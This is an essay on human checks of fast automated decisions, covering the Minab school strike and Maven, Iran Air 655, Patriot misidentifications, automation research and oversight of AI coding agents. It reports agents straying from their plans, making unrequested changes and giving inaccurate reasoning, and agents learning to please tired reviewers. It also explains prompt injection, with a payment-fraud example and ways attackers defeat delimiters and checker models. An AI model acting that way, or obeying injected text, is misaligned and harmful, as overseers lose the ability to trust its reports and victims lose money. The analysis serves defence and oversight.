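On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, the vast majority of them children, and at least 95 wounded. Iranian state media have given higher figures.

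The school building had once been part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, which shows that a wall was built between the school and the base between 2013 and 2016. Just Security reports that in those years the watchtowers also came down, the site gained three entrances for the public, and the school got blue and pink walls and a playing field marked out on its tarmac. The school also had a website, and Torpey notes that it appeared on Google Maps.

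According to Just Security, the Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the building as part of the base, and officers at Central Command (CENTCOM, which runs American operations in the Middle East) reportedly used that label to draw up the strike coordinates without checking it against recent images.

Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that an analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises the report as carried by the Los Angeles Times, says the tool was not linked to the official target database, so the analyst's remarks never reached the people choosing targets. The Decoder's headline describes the remarks as a note that the site was a school, but the more detailed accounts mention only "changes". These would have been a reason to look again, but not proof of what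 the building had become.

The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing things in. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years late. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB. Reviewers looked at the Minab building several times over the years, but nobody updated its entry.

CNN's reporting suggests that there was a check for outdated information and that people overrode it. In *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen reports that the databases carried warnings that information on potential Iranian targets was severely out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes anyway. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings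 before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, drawing on earlier CNN reporting, adds that analysts couldn't update all the information before the strikes began.

### Maven and the missing reviewers

CENTCOM was using Palantir's Maven Smart System software. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes how Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture, identifies the unit best placed to strike a target, and proposes how to do it. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude model was part of the system and that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

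Bloomberg's second report, in September 2026, drew on officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased inquiry. As Torpey recounts it, staff put the Minab site into Maven along with other candidates, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. Work on the target list that had once taken hours took minutes. Some users expected Maven to flag old records or contradictions in the intelligence, though it isn't clear why. This is an unusual kind of automation bias, because these users relied on a check that may never have existed.

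Palantir told Bloomberg that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* gives a similar account, citing former military leaders. They said the base would have been a "deliberate target", chosen in advance from a list the military had built up over decades, whereas AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets. The site could have been on the list long before Maven existed, and Maven could still have moved it to the top without anyone checking it properly.

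There were also few people left to do the checking. Officials told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm had shrunk by roughly 90% in recent years, to fewer than 20 people, and that CENTCOM's own team had gone from ten people to one. None of them reviewed the Minab site before the launch. The military also has an optional procedure called target vetting, in which analysts check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder reports that CENTCOM reviewed its targets before the war, but that it is not publicly known whether this included vetting.

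### How much is known about Minab

The evidence that the United States hit the school is strong. Cohen reports that within a week, the military's initial damage assessments pointed to American responsibility. CENTCOM commander Admiral Brad Cooper later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, which is cautious wording but not a denial. A United Nations fact-finding mission reached the same conclusion in September. AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission found the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile or damage from a strike on the base next door. Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) reports that the mission also blamed the failure to update the databases and confirm the target, which it considered more than negligence.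 The White House and the State Department rejected the findings.

The claim that the record was outdated is nearly as well supported, because satellite images and several sets of sources agree on it. The claims about Maven and staffing are weaker. Many outlets have repeated them, but most of those articles trace back to Bloomberg, which relied on anonymous officials. As in the alarm calculation, ten articles based on one report provide about as much evidence as the report alone. CNN's account of the bypassed warnings rests on separate reporting, though its sources are also anonymous and might overlap with Bloomberg's.

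The intended target was unclear at first. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a Washington Post report in which one source said the building was on the list as a factory and another mentioned an arms depot in the area. Later accounts agree that the intended target was an IRGC facility.

The inquiry should answer most of these questions, but the Pentagon hasn't published it. According to Cohen, an officer from outside CENTCOM submitted a version in April, CENTCOM held on to it, and by early July nobody had ordered the full intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. An American official told CNN that the inquiry was meant to replace that review and that the delay reflected failures going back years. In October, EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reported that the inquiry was still unpublished and the role of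 AI unresolved.

### Speed or stale data?

One reading of Minab is that incorrect data led to the children's deaths and the speed was incidental. The record had been wrong for about a decade, most of it before the military had any AI capable of recommending targets. Experts told Semafor that the building would have come off the list if anyone had identified it as a school. Slow review had also failed, since people had looked at the entry several times without correcting it.

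The other reading is that old data is normal and the last check before a strike exists to catch it. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Bloomberg's sources said this pace left less time for additional confirmation. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that former officials think the systems largely worked as programmed, but that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to keep control of decisions made with AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

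The stale record was probably a necessary cause, and speed probably removed the best remaining chance to catch it. Which mattered more depends partly on facts only the inquiry can establish, such as who saw the warnings and whether anyone asked for more time.

Still, "people couldn't keep up" is too generous an explanation. Minab involved a volume shortfall, not a latency shortfall, because the target was a fixed building on a list made in advance rather than a missile that would land in 20 seconds. If checking each target against recent images took half an hour, 63 people could have checked 1,000 targets in one day, as in the earlier example, and the American military could easily have found that many. One person working 40 hours a week would have needed about 12 and a half weeks, and CENTCOM's civilian harm team had one person.

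### Changes after the strike

CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, which relies on Bloomberg's reporting. The software can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is in civilian or military use. CENTCOM has also added more public information to the process and tightened its procedures for updating planned targets before a strike. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new features had already caught some anomalies.

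Using public information may be the most valuable of these changes, because a school's website doesn't depend on a military database. A tool that only rechecks the old intelligence can find contradictions within it, but can't detect that all of it is out of date.

Maven still can't correct the official database by itself, so an error it flags for one strike could return in the next target list unless a person also fixes the entry. Nobody has published how many bad targets the new features miss or how many good ones they flag by mistake, so there is no way yet to tell how well they work.

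### Inputs that an adversary can write

Nobody planted the false record at Minab. AI agents face a harder problem because they often read material that an attacker has written for them. Boyd's pilots got inside an opponent's decision cycle by acting faster than the opponent. Raghavan and Schneier (2025) argue in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* that an attacker can now get inside an agent's cycle by supplying what it observes, in which case the agent's speed is no advantage.

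The main example is prompt injection, an attack that the programmer Simon Willison identified in 2022. A language model receives its owner's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and nothing in its design reliably separates them. An attacker can therefore put an instruction on a web page, and an agent that reads the page may carry it out.

Suppose an agent that pays a company's bills receives an email from a real supplier whose account an attacker has taken over, asking it to send future payments to a new bank account. The source looks right, the email is a minute old, and the signature is valid. The agent checks the supplier's website, which shows the same account number because the attacker has changed the website too. The attacker wrote both, though they look like independent sources. A phone call to someone the company already knows would probably expose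 the fraud, but it would take minutes, and the agent works in seconds.

Raghavan and Schneier doubt that prompt injection can be solved within current language models. Attackers can include the special symbols that developers use to mark the edges of untrusted text, and they can claim a higher rank when developers rank some instructions above others. A second model that checks the first gives attackers another target. The damage can also last, because an agent that summarises a conversation may copy the malicious instruction into the summary and read it again later.

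They summarize the tradeoff as "Fast, smart, secure; pick any two." An agent that is fast and smart can't verify its inputs. One that is smart and secure has to check everything slowly. One that is fast and secure must have deliberately limited abilities, like a payment agent that can only send money to accounts on an existing list. Because verification takes time, they regard speed as a weakness in itself, since decisions made in milliseconds lead to compromises just as quickly.

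The argument about mixed instructions and data is convincing, but the three-way choice is too stark. Security comes in degrees, and a company can let an agent read anything while restricting only the few actions that would do serious harm. Raghavan and Schneier also exaggerate the contrast with Boyd's pilots when they say that radar returns couldn't lie about physics, since they acknowledge in the same passage that stealth and jamming fooled radar. Deceiving an agent is easier, though, because anyone can write a web page, while jamming a radar takes equipment and some proximity to the target.

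Their argument also affects the alarm calculation, which assumes that false alarms happen by accident. If an attacker can trigger one sensor at will, its alarms are weak evidence of a real attack. If the attacker can trigger all three, the 99% in the table no longer applies.

### Which checks can run at machine speed

Software can do part of each check almost instantly, but the part left over for people varies a lot.

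| Check | What software can do at machine speed | What still takes a person or advance work |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Read the label of origin and reject inputs without one | Judge whether the source is honest and competent |
| Age | Compare the observation date with a limit | Set the limit, and look again when it has passed |
| Independence | Compare recorded origins and find copies | Map shared causes of error before the system is in use |
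| Tampering | Verify checksums and signatures | Detect a deceived sensor or a dishonest author |
| What is missing | List expected reports that have not arrived | Think of information that nobody expected |

Software can also find contradictions between databases, which is probably the most useful automatic check for a case like Minab. The Decoder mentions a proposal to compare targets automatically with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. A computer could do this for 1,000 targets in far less time than it takes to plan one strike. But it can only compare databases it can reach, and the 2019 remarks were in a database that nobody had connected.

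An automatic check also needs to have a consequence when it finds a problem. If CNN's sources are right, the warnings about old data appeared and commanders went ahead anyway. A stronger design would take a target off the list when its record is too old and put it back only after a named person has looked at a recent image.

That design would take staff time and sometimes hold back a genuine military target. How much time depends on the state of the records. If 5% of 1,000 targets fail the age check and each takes half an hour to clear, the work takes 25 person-hours, which four people could finish in a day. If 60% fail, it takes 300 person-hours, and commanders in a hurry will again be tempted to switch the check off.

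## Checking how the situation is understood

The crew of the USS Gettysburg and the planners of the Minab strike relied on wrong information. In 1988 the crew of another American cruiser, the USS Vincennes, had accurate information on their screens and still shot down an airliner. Checking the information can't catch this kind of error, so somebody has to check how people interpret it.

### Iran Air Flight 655

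On the morning of 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both airlines and the Iranian military. It was a scheduled flight to Dubai, running 27 minutes late, with about 290 people on board. The ship's crew mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter. Captain William Rogers fired two missiles at it, killing everyone on board.

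The ship's combat system, Aegis, recorded what its sensors measured and which buttons the operators pressed. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compares those recordings with the crew's reports and recollections:

| | What the system recorded | What crew members reported or believed |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, to almost 13,000 feet at launch | Descending, to about 7,800 feet |
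| Speed | About 385 knots | About 445 knots |
| IFF signal | A code in the mode that airliners use | For a moment, a military code associated with Iranian F-14s |
| Position | Inside a civil air corridor 20 miles wide, 3.4 miles from its centre | Too far off centre for an airliner, and apparently moving to attack |

Just over seven minutes passed between the first radar contact and the decision to fire. Rogers knew of a possible threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds, and he spent most of that time on the gunboats and a jammed gun. General George Crist, who reviewed the inquiry as head of Central Command, estimated that the captain really had less than a minute to decide.

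The inquiry gave a good explanation for the military code. An operator selected the aircraft as it left Bandar Abbas and queried its transponder. His equipment accepted replies only from a set distance, which he had to adjust by hand as the plane moved. He did not adjust it for almost 90 seconds, so the equipment was still accepting replies from the airport, where a military aircraft on the ground probably sent the code. He then announced that the plane was an F-14.

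The altitude reports are harder to explain. Rogers received correct figures until the plane was about 15 miles away. In the 20 to 30 seconds before he decided, an officer began calling out that it was descending, although that officer's own console would have shown it climbing. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that people who are sure what is happening unconsciously distort new data to fit their belief. The inquiry also considered the possibility that the officer read out the distance, which was falling, and others heard it as altitude. The figure of 7,800 feet matches the plane's altitude 33 seconds after the first missile hit, so some witnesses may have remembered the altitude of the falling wreck.

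*The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a later Navy history, gives another explanation. The computer had changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131 and reused the old number for an American jet descending towards its carrier. When Rogers asked about 4474, he got correct information about the American jet instead of the airliner. The inquiry's timeline partly supports this, since it shows an operator briefly calling up track 4474 when it belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots. Scenario fulfilment may still explain why nobody noticed the contradiction.

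### Did the misreading matter?

Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the errors probably didn't change the outcome. The aircraft had left a military airfield, was heading straight for the ship and ignored repeated warnings, and an attacker could have used a civil code or an air corridor as cover. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. The inquiry said Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data.

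The Los Angeles Times' *Tragedy Without Blame* noted that at least one other ship had the same information and read it correctly. This was the frigate USS Sides, whose captain saw that the plane was climbing steadily, detected no fighter radar, and concluded that it was no threat. According to Cox, he assumed that the Vincennes understood the situation better than he did and did not share his assessment. Cox also reports that other commanders blamed Rogers for creating the emergency by chasing the gunboats too aggressively, which took the Vincennes into Iranian waters.

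The Sides is a slightly unfair comparison, because the plane wasn't flying towards it. Still, Crist's view seems more convincing than Crowe's. The officer advising Rogers on air threats passed on the report of a descent without checking it, and later said of his colleagues, "I had no reason to doubt them." The correct altitude was on the console in front of him, and he had time to look even with less than a minute left.

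### Three levels of awareness

The engineer Mica Endsley divides situation awareness into three levels. The first is perceiving what is there, such as an aircraft's altitude. The second is understanding what it means, such as that a plane climbing steadily along an air corridor is probably an airliner. The third is predicting what will happen next, such as that the plane will pass overhead and carry on to Dubai.

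Someone who misreads an altitude will probably misjudge the plane. If the scenario-fulfilment explanation is right, a mistaken belief can also distort what people perceive, so asking a crew whether they are sure is a weak test of their understanding.

In Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, researchers freeze a simulation at an unexpected moment, question the operator about all three levels, and compare the answers with the true state of the simulation. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, used it with 30 students who had to eliminate coloured boxes before the boxes reached the centre of a screen. Each student did four ten-minute trials, with varying amounts of help from a computer. Two trials included three random freezes for questions. In the other two, the automation failed three times,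 and the student had to do everything by hand for a minute.

The students dealt with more boxes when the computer helped carry out their decisions than when they worked entirely by hand, but fewer when it also helped devise the strategy. Automation can therefore help or hurt depending on which function it takes over, which is a good reason to treat the functions separately, as Parasuraman and colleagues proposed.

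Freezing also helps answer a common objection to the concept of situation awareness, that it is circular. Investigators explain a bad response by saying that people lost situation awareness, but their evidence for the loss is the bad response itself. A test taken before anything goes wrong provides separate evidence. However, nobody can freeze a real air battle, and the answers partly measure memory. High scores also may not predict good performance as well as some researchers claim. One review found a strong link, but critics say it counted only the results that showed one.

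### Checks that take seconds

One quick check crews can use during a real event is to restate the situation aloud. This works only if the speaker reads the data again, because otherwise it spreads the first person's mistake. A speaker who says "track 4131, twelve thousand feet, climbing" gives everyone something to compare with their own screens, while one who says "F-14 inbound" only repeats a conclusion. Including the track number would also have guarded against the mix-up that Cox describes.

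Another way to check is to predict what the system will do next and then see whether it does. A person who expects a defence system to ignore an aircraft, and sees it assign a missile instead, has misunderstood either the aircraft or the system, and should find out which before the missile is launched. The person has to make the prediction before seeing what the system does, because almost any action can seem reasonable afterwards.

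The most useful check is probably to name a rival explanation and the evidence that would favour it. On the Vincennes, one officer stood up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge it, and the crew carried on as before. To use the suggestion, somebody had to ask how an airliner would look different from an F-14. An airliner from Bandar Abbas to Dubai would also fly towards the ship, and its busy pilot might well miss a warning on an emergency frequency. As in the earlier alarm calculation, evidence that is equally likely under both explanations leaves the odds unchanged. But if 90% of airliners at that distance would be climbing steadily and only 30% of attackers would, seeing a steady climb triples the odds that the plane is an airliner.

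Those percentages are invented, and no crew would do this calculation during a fight. They only need to know beforehand which one or two readings distinguish the likely explanations, and then check them. Formal methods for questioning assumptions are more thorough but take longer.

### Bainbridge's ironies

These checks rely on people who know the situation and the work well, and automation tends to erode both kinds of knowledge. Bainbridge explained why in the classic paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate what they can and leave people the rest, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails. But people mostly learn the skills for those jobs by doing the work that is now automated.

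Manual skill fades first. An experienced chemical plant operator can move a process smoothly to a new setting, while a beginner overshoots and corrects repeatedly. After years of only monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like the beginner. Yet people usually take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which requires more skill than average.

People who take over in an emergency also have to act without a feel for the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to develop one.

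Monitoring doesn't preserve that feel. Bainbridge cited studies showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making them write down the readings doesn't help much, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 whose autopilot corrected for a failing engine until it no longer could. The pilots, who hadn't noticed the problem, recovered only after the plane had fallen thousands of feet over the Pacific.

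Companies install a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account. A person therefore can't check in real time that it is following its rules, and can only judge at a "meta-level" whether the results seem acceptable. Bainbridge wrote that if people must follow each decision, the computer has to work by methods and at a pace they can follow, even if that is less efficient.

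The paper is an argument based on examples, with no estimate of how large these effects are. Later experiments have supported much of that argument.

### When operators become passive

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, asked people to make navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that recommends choices. They compared five levels of automation, from people deciding alone to the program deciding everything. At the levels in between, the program gave advice, acted only with the person's consent, or acted unless the person vetoed its choice. Then the program failed, and everyone had to decide without it.

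People who had relied on full automation took longer to decide after the failure, and slower decisions were associated with lower situation awareness. They perceived the basic facts about as well as before but understood less well what those facts meant. People who kept more control lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause of the loss was the change from actively working on the problem to passively processing the program's answers.

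This is fairly strong evidence for Bainbridge's point about taking over, but it doesn't show that automation makes people worse at the job while the automation is working. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) found that people supervising a simulated system did better with automated aids than without them. Those using the most highly automated aid had trouble returning to manual work. An organisation may reasonably accept this difficulty if failures are rare and mild, but not if the person is there mainly to prevent a catastrophe.

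### Taking over a car

A short takeover time can be misleading, as studies of automated driving show. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found that drivers took an average of about 2.7 seconds to regain control when prompted. In a simulator study, *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), some drivers took more than 20 seconds when there was no emergency.

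These times measure when a driver starts to steer, brake or switch off the automation. Understanding the road takes longer. For *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 people traffic videos lasting 1 to 20 seconds, then asked them to place the surrounding cars on a plan of the road and estimate their speeds. People placed the cars more accurately as the videos got longer, up to about 7 to 12 seconds, and their speed estimates were still improving at 20 seconds.

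At 70 miles per hour, a car travels about 85 metres in 2.7 seconds and more than 600 metres in 20. For much of the longer distance, the driver has hands on the wheel but only a partial idea of what the other cars are doing. That may be enough to brake in a straight line, but it is a poor basis for changing lanes. A carmaker that designs its warnings around 2.7 seconds assumes that drivers know what to do as soon as they have control.

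### Patriot in 2003

People can also understand everything on the display without knowing why the machine put it there. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. Its operators saw the symbol for such a missile coming towards them, knew what it meant and had about a minute to respond. They fired in what they believed was self-defence.

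The British military inquiry found that the system's criteria for recognising these missiles were too broad. They were based on how an object was flying and covered many types of missile from around the world, so a friendly jet descending towards its base could fit them. The jet's IFF was probably not working either. The operators' training had emphasised reacting quickly and trusting the system, and had not taught them enough about identifying false alarms. On 2 April, another Patriot misidentified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot.

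The Patriot crew read the symbol correctly and understood its usual meaning. Unlike the Vincennes crew, they wouldn't have found the error by rereading their screens, because the label itself was wrong. Restating the situation aloud would only have repeated "missile inbound". They needed to know that the system could also give this label to an aircraft coming in to land, and they had no time to learn that during the engagement.

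### Supervising AI agents

People who supervise AI agents have a similar difficulty, but an agent also describes its own plans in fluent prose. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites surveys in which the share of developers using agents rose from 31% in 2025 to 59% in April 2026, so many people are new to supervising them.

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. Many worked hard on a plan with the agent before it started work. Afterwards, several treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done, and checked it instead of the code. One said, "I just look at the plan", and didn't care what the agent did in between. This saves a lot of time, but it works only if the agent follows its plan. Other participants had seen agents forget earlier decisions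 or make changes nobody had requested.

Few of the developers watched the agents work. Those who looked at an agent's written reasoning mostly skimmed it to see whether it matched the result. One estimated that these explanations were wrong about 10% of the time but did not lose confidence. Some developers gained confidence when two different agents agreed, though the agents may not have been independent.

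The interviews also fit Bainbridge's account of lost familiarity. One developer spent a long time on a change as small as a font size because a machine, not the developer, had written the code. Another had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He had reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit", but he didn't understand much of what he saw.

One participant, however, read and approved every line, because colleagues relied on him to know exactly how the code behaved. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), based on 13 observations and a survey of 99 people, similarly found that experienced developers planned carefully, supervised actively and gave agents only a few tasks at a time, although they didn't always read the code. The interview study had only 17 participants, 12 of whom worked at the same company. Its participants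 also mostly gave agents small jobs, which were safer to leave unwatched because an agent has more opportunities to depart from its plan on longer ones.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They expect people who supervise agents to lose the skills and critical habits that supervision requires. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which developers train agents on the approvals of tired reviewers, and the agents learn to produce whatever such reviewers accept.

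It is plausible that supervising AI agents erodes people's skills, but the evidence is still thin. Most of it comes from research on older automation, people's own reports, and studies of other uses of AI, including one that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a chatbot. To show that supervision has this effect, researchers would need to test the same people's unaided work before and after months of supervising agents, and compare them with people who had kept doing the work themselves. Organisations probably shouldn't wait for that study, since an hour of unaided practice a week is a small burden compared with discovering in an emergency that nobody understands the system.

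Mitchell and colleagues recommend such practice, along with asking reviewers to record their own view before they see the agent's, and prompting them with questions like "what evidence would change your mind?" They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether reviewers notice. Bainbridge warned against raising a computer's failure rate to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting it. Planted errors are probably still worthwhile if they are rare and reviewers know about the practice, but someone must make sure that any errors reviewers miss are removed before the output is used.

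### Knowing the rules instead of the events

People can't understand each event before a machine acts on it at machine speed, but they can understand the rules and conditions under which it acts. For example, a Patriot operator can know which kinds of flight the system treats as a missile, which friendly aircraft might fly that way, and what happens when identification friend or foe (IFF) fails. This is a practical version of Bainbridge's meta-level. It also lets the overseer act in advance, such as by restricting automatic fire near an airbase.

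Organisations need to test whether overseers understand the system, because people easily mistake familiarity with its display for understanding. In a simple test, an examiner gives overseers a set of cases and asks what the machine will do in each and why. The examiner then runs the cases through the machine and compares the results with their answers. This test is adapted from Endsley's freeze method, but the questions are about the machine's rules.

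If an overseer misunderstands one rule that affects 5% of ordinary cases, a test of 20 randomly chosen cases has about a 36% chance of including none of those cases (0.95²⁰), so the overseer could easily get full marks. A better test includes cases chosen to fall near the edge of a rule, such as a friendly jet descending with a broken transponder. Overseers should retake the test whenever the software, the surroundings or the machine's task changes, since any of these changes can make a correct understanding out of date.

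Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can rehearse a fault that nobody has thought of. Overseers can still use a simulator to practise general strategies for unfamiliar problems. She argued that if a failure would unfold within seconds and have unacceptable consequences, the system needs a reliable automatic response and should not be built without one.

AI agents are harder to know in this way because no written list of rules determines what a language model will do. Overseers can learn which kinds of task an agent tends to get wrong, and can know its permissions exactly, such as which files it can delete and whether it can spend money. Unlike a plan, permissions enforced by other software limit the agent even when it does something unexpected. Many supervisors don't yet know even this much. Some of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed carefully maintained lists of things their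 agents must never delete, but others had never looked beyond the default settings. One, whose agent had been set up by another team, didn't know which model it ran on.

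## Challenging the assumptions behind a decision

An overseer can know a system's rules perfectly and still not notice what they depend on. The Patriot's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were safe only if no friendly aircraft flew in a similar way. That was an assumption, something people treat as true without checking each time. Nobody could act without assumptions, and most are harmless, but the dangerous ones would change the decision if they were false.

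Intelligence agencies, armies and businesses have several methods for finding dangerous assumptions. All of them were designed for people with time to talk, and some are much more popular than the evidence for them justifies.

### Listing and grading assumptions

The simplest method is the key assumptions check. A group of about four to eight people can do it in an hour or two, and it helps if one or two of them didn't work on the plan. Each person separately writes down what must be true for the decision to work. The group then combines the lists and discusses why they believe each assumption, when it might stop being true, and what they would do differently if it were false. They grade each one as well supported, supported with reservations, or unsupported. Someone has to investigate any unsupported assumption that the decision relies on.

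*A Tradecraft Primer*, a US government handbook for intelligence analysts, illustrates the method with the sniper attacks around Washington in October 2002. Police looked for a white van because witnesses had mentioned one, and many people assumed the sniper was a white man acting alone. The killers were two Black men in a blue Chevrolet. Listing the assumptions might have shown how little evidence there was for the van, though it wouldn't have identified the killers.

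The case for this method rests mostly on common sense and the experience of people who use it. That may be enough to justify using it, since it takes little effort, but a completed list does not prove that a plan is sound.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Analysis of competing hypotheses, or ACH, is a more elaborate way of considering rival explanations. Richards Heuer, a former CIA officer, described it in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). It takes an analyst or small group a few hours to a few days. They draw a table with the possible explanations as columns and the evidence as rows, and mark whether each piece of evidence fits each explanation. They set aside evidence that fits every explanation, because it can't help them choose. They then pick the explanation with the least evidence against it, ignoring the evidence in its favour because the same fact can fit several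 explanations. Finally, they check how much their conclusion depends on any one piece of evidence, and list future events that would support or undermine the conclusion.

Government handbooks in the United States and Britain recommend the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), but the evidence for it is weak. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, tested it on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation. Half were given a half-day of training in ACH and used it, while the rest used whatever method they liked. All had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, using 12 pieces of evidence and the size of each tribe. The right tribe was chosen by 36% of those using ACH and 33% of the others, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

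The groups were small, so ACH could have lowered accuracy by up to 24 percentage points or raised it by up to 29. The findings about how the analysts worked are more useful. Only 12% of those using ACH considered the sizes of the tribes, compared with 52% of the others. The evidence alone fitted the Conda and the Acanda about equally well, and the Conda were the right answer because there were six times as many of them. ACH has no step for using such information. Most of the trained analysts also ignored the instruction to count only the evidence against each explanation, and over a third reached a conclusion that didn't match their own table.

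Defenders of ACH could fairly reply that its main benefit is getting people to think of more explanations, which this experiment couldn't test because the analysts already had all four. But Dhami and colleagues also reviewed the earlier trials and found them too small to settle much, with 24 participants in one and 27 in another. An agency that uses ACH to make its analysts more accurate is relying on an unproven assumption.

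### Devil's advocates and real dissenters

A devil's advocate is someone a group appoints to argue against the option it prefers. The advocate prepares the best opposing case, presents it in a meeting and answers questions before the group decides. This takes the advocate some preparation and everyone else perhaps half an hour.

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues tested whether it matters that the advocate is only playing a part. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of their experiments, in which people discussed a compensation case with what they took to be other participants, whose arguments the researchers had written in advance. Most of the group favoured low compensation, and in some versions one person argued for a high amount. This person's arguments were the same whether participants believed the person was sincere or knew that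 the experimenter had assigned the role. Afterwards, everyone listed their thoughts about the case.

People who had faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of further reasons for their original view, while a sincere dissenter made them think more widely. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Brown and Rogers went on to count and rate the solutions that people proposed. They tried three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion was unknown, one whose opinion matched the role, and one whose opinion contradicted it. People proposed more and better solutions when they faced a sincere dissenter than when they faced any of the three.

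In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says people can't really argue with someone who is pretending to disagree. She adds that a majority gets its power from being unanimous, so even a dissenter who is wrong makes it easier for others to disagree.

Devil's advocates can still be useful. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, compared them with dialectical inquiry, in which a group debates two opposing plans. Among 25 groups working on a complicated planning task, those with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer. But a leader should first find out whether anyone already disagrees, for example by asking everyone to write down their view before the meeting. Aboard the USS Vincennes, the officer who said "possible COMAIR"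 was a sincere dissenter, so the crew needed to check whether he was right, not appoint a devil's advocate.

### The premortem

In a premortem, people imagine that their plan has already failed and explain why. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) made the method popular in business. The leader describes the plan and announces that it has failed spectacularly. Everyone separately writes down every reason they can think of, including those they would normally keep to themselves out of politeness. They take turns reading out one reason each until they have recorded them all, and the leader uses the list to improve the plan. In one of Klein's examples, a team was building software to help plan air campaigns. A member who had been silent until then pointed out that the software would run too slowly on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a shortcut that solved the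 problem, but had been reluctant to mention it.

The method's scientific reputation comes largely from experiments published in 1989 by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, who asked people to explain events that either had happened or might happen. People gave about 30% more reasons when they treated the event as certain, and setting it in the past rather than the future made little difference. Klein wrote that this kind of imagining improves people's ability to "correctly identify reasons" by 30%, but Collins points out in *The premortem* that the researchers counted the reasons without assessing their quality. The extra reasons a team lists may therefore be bad ones.

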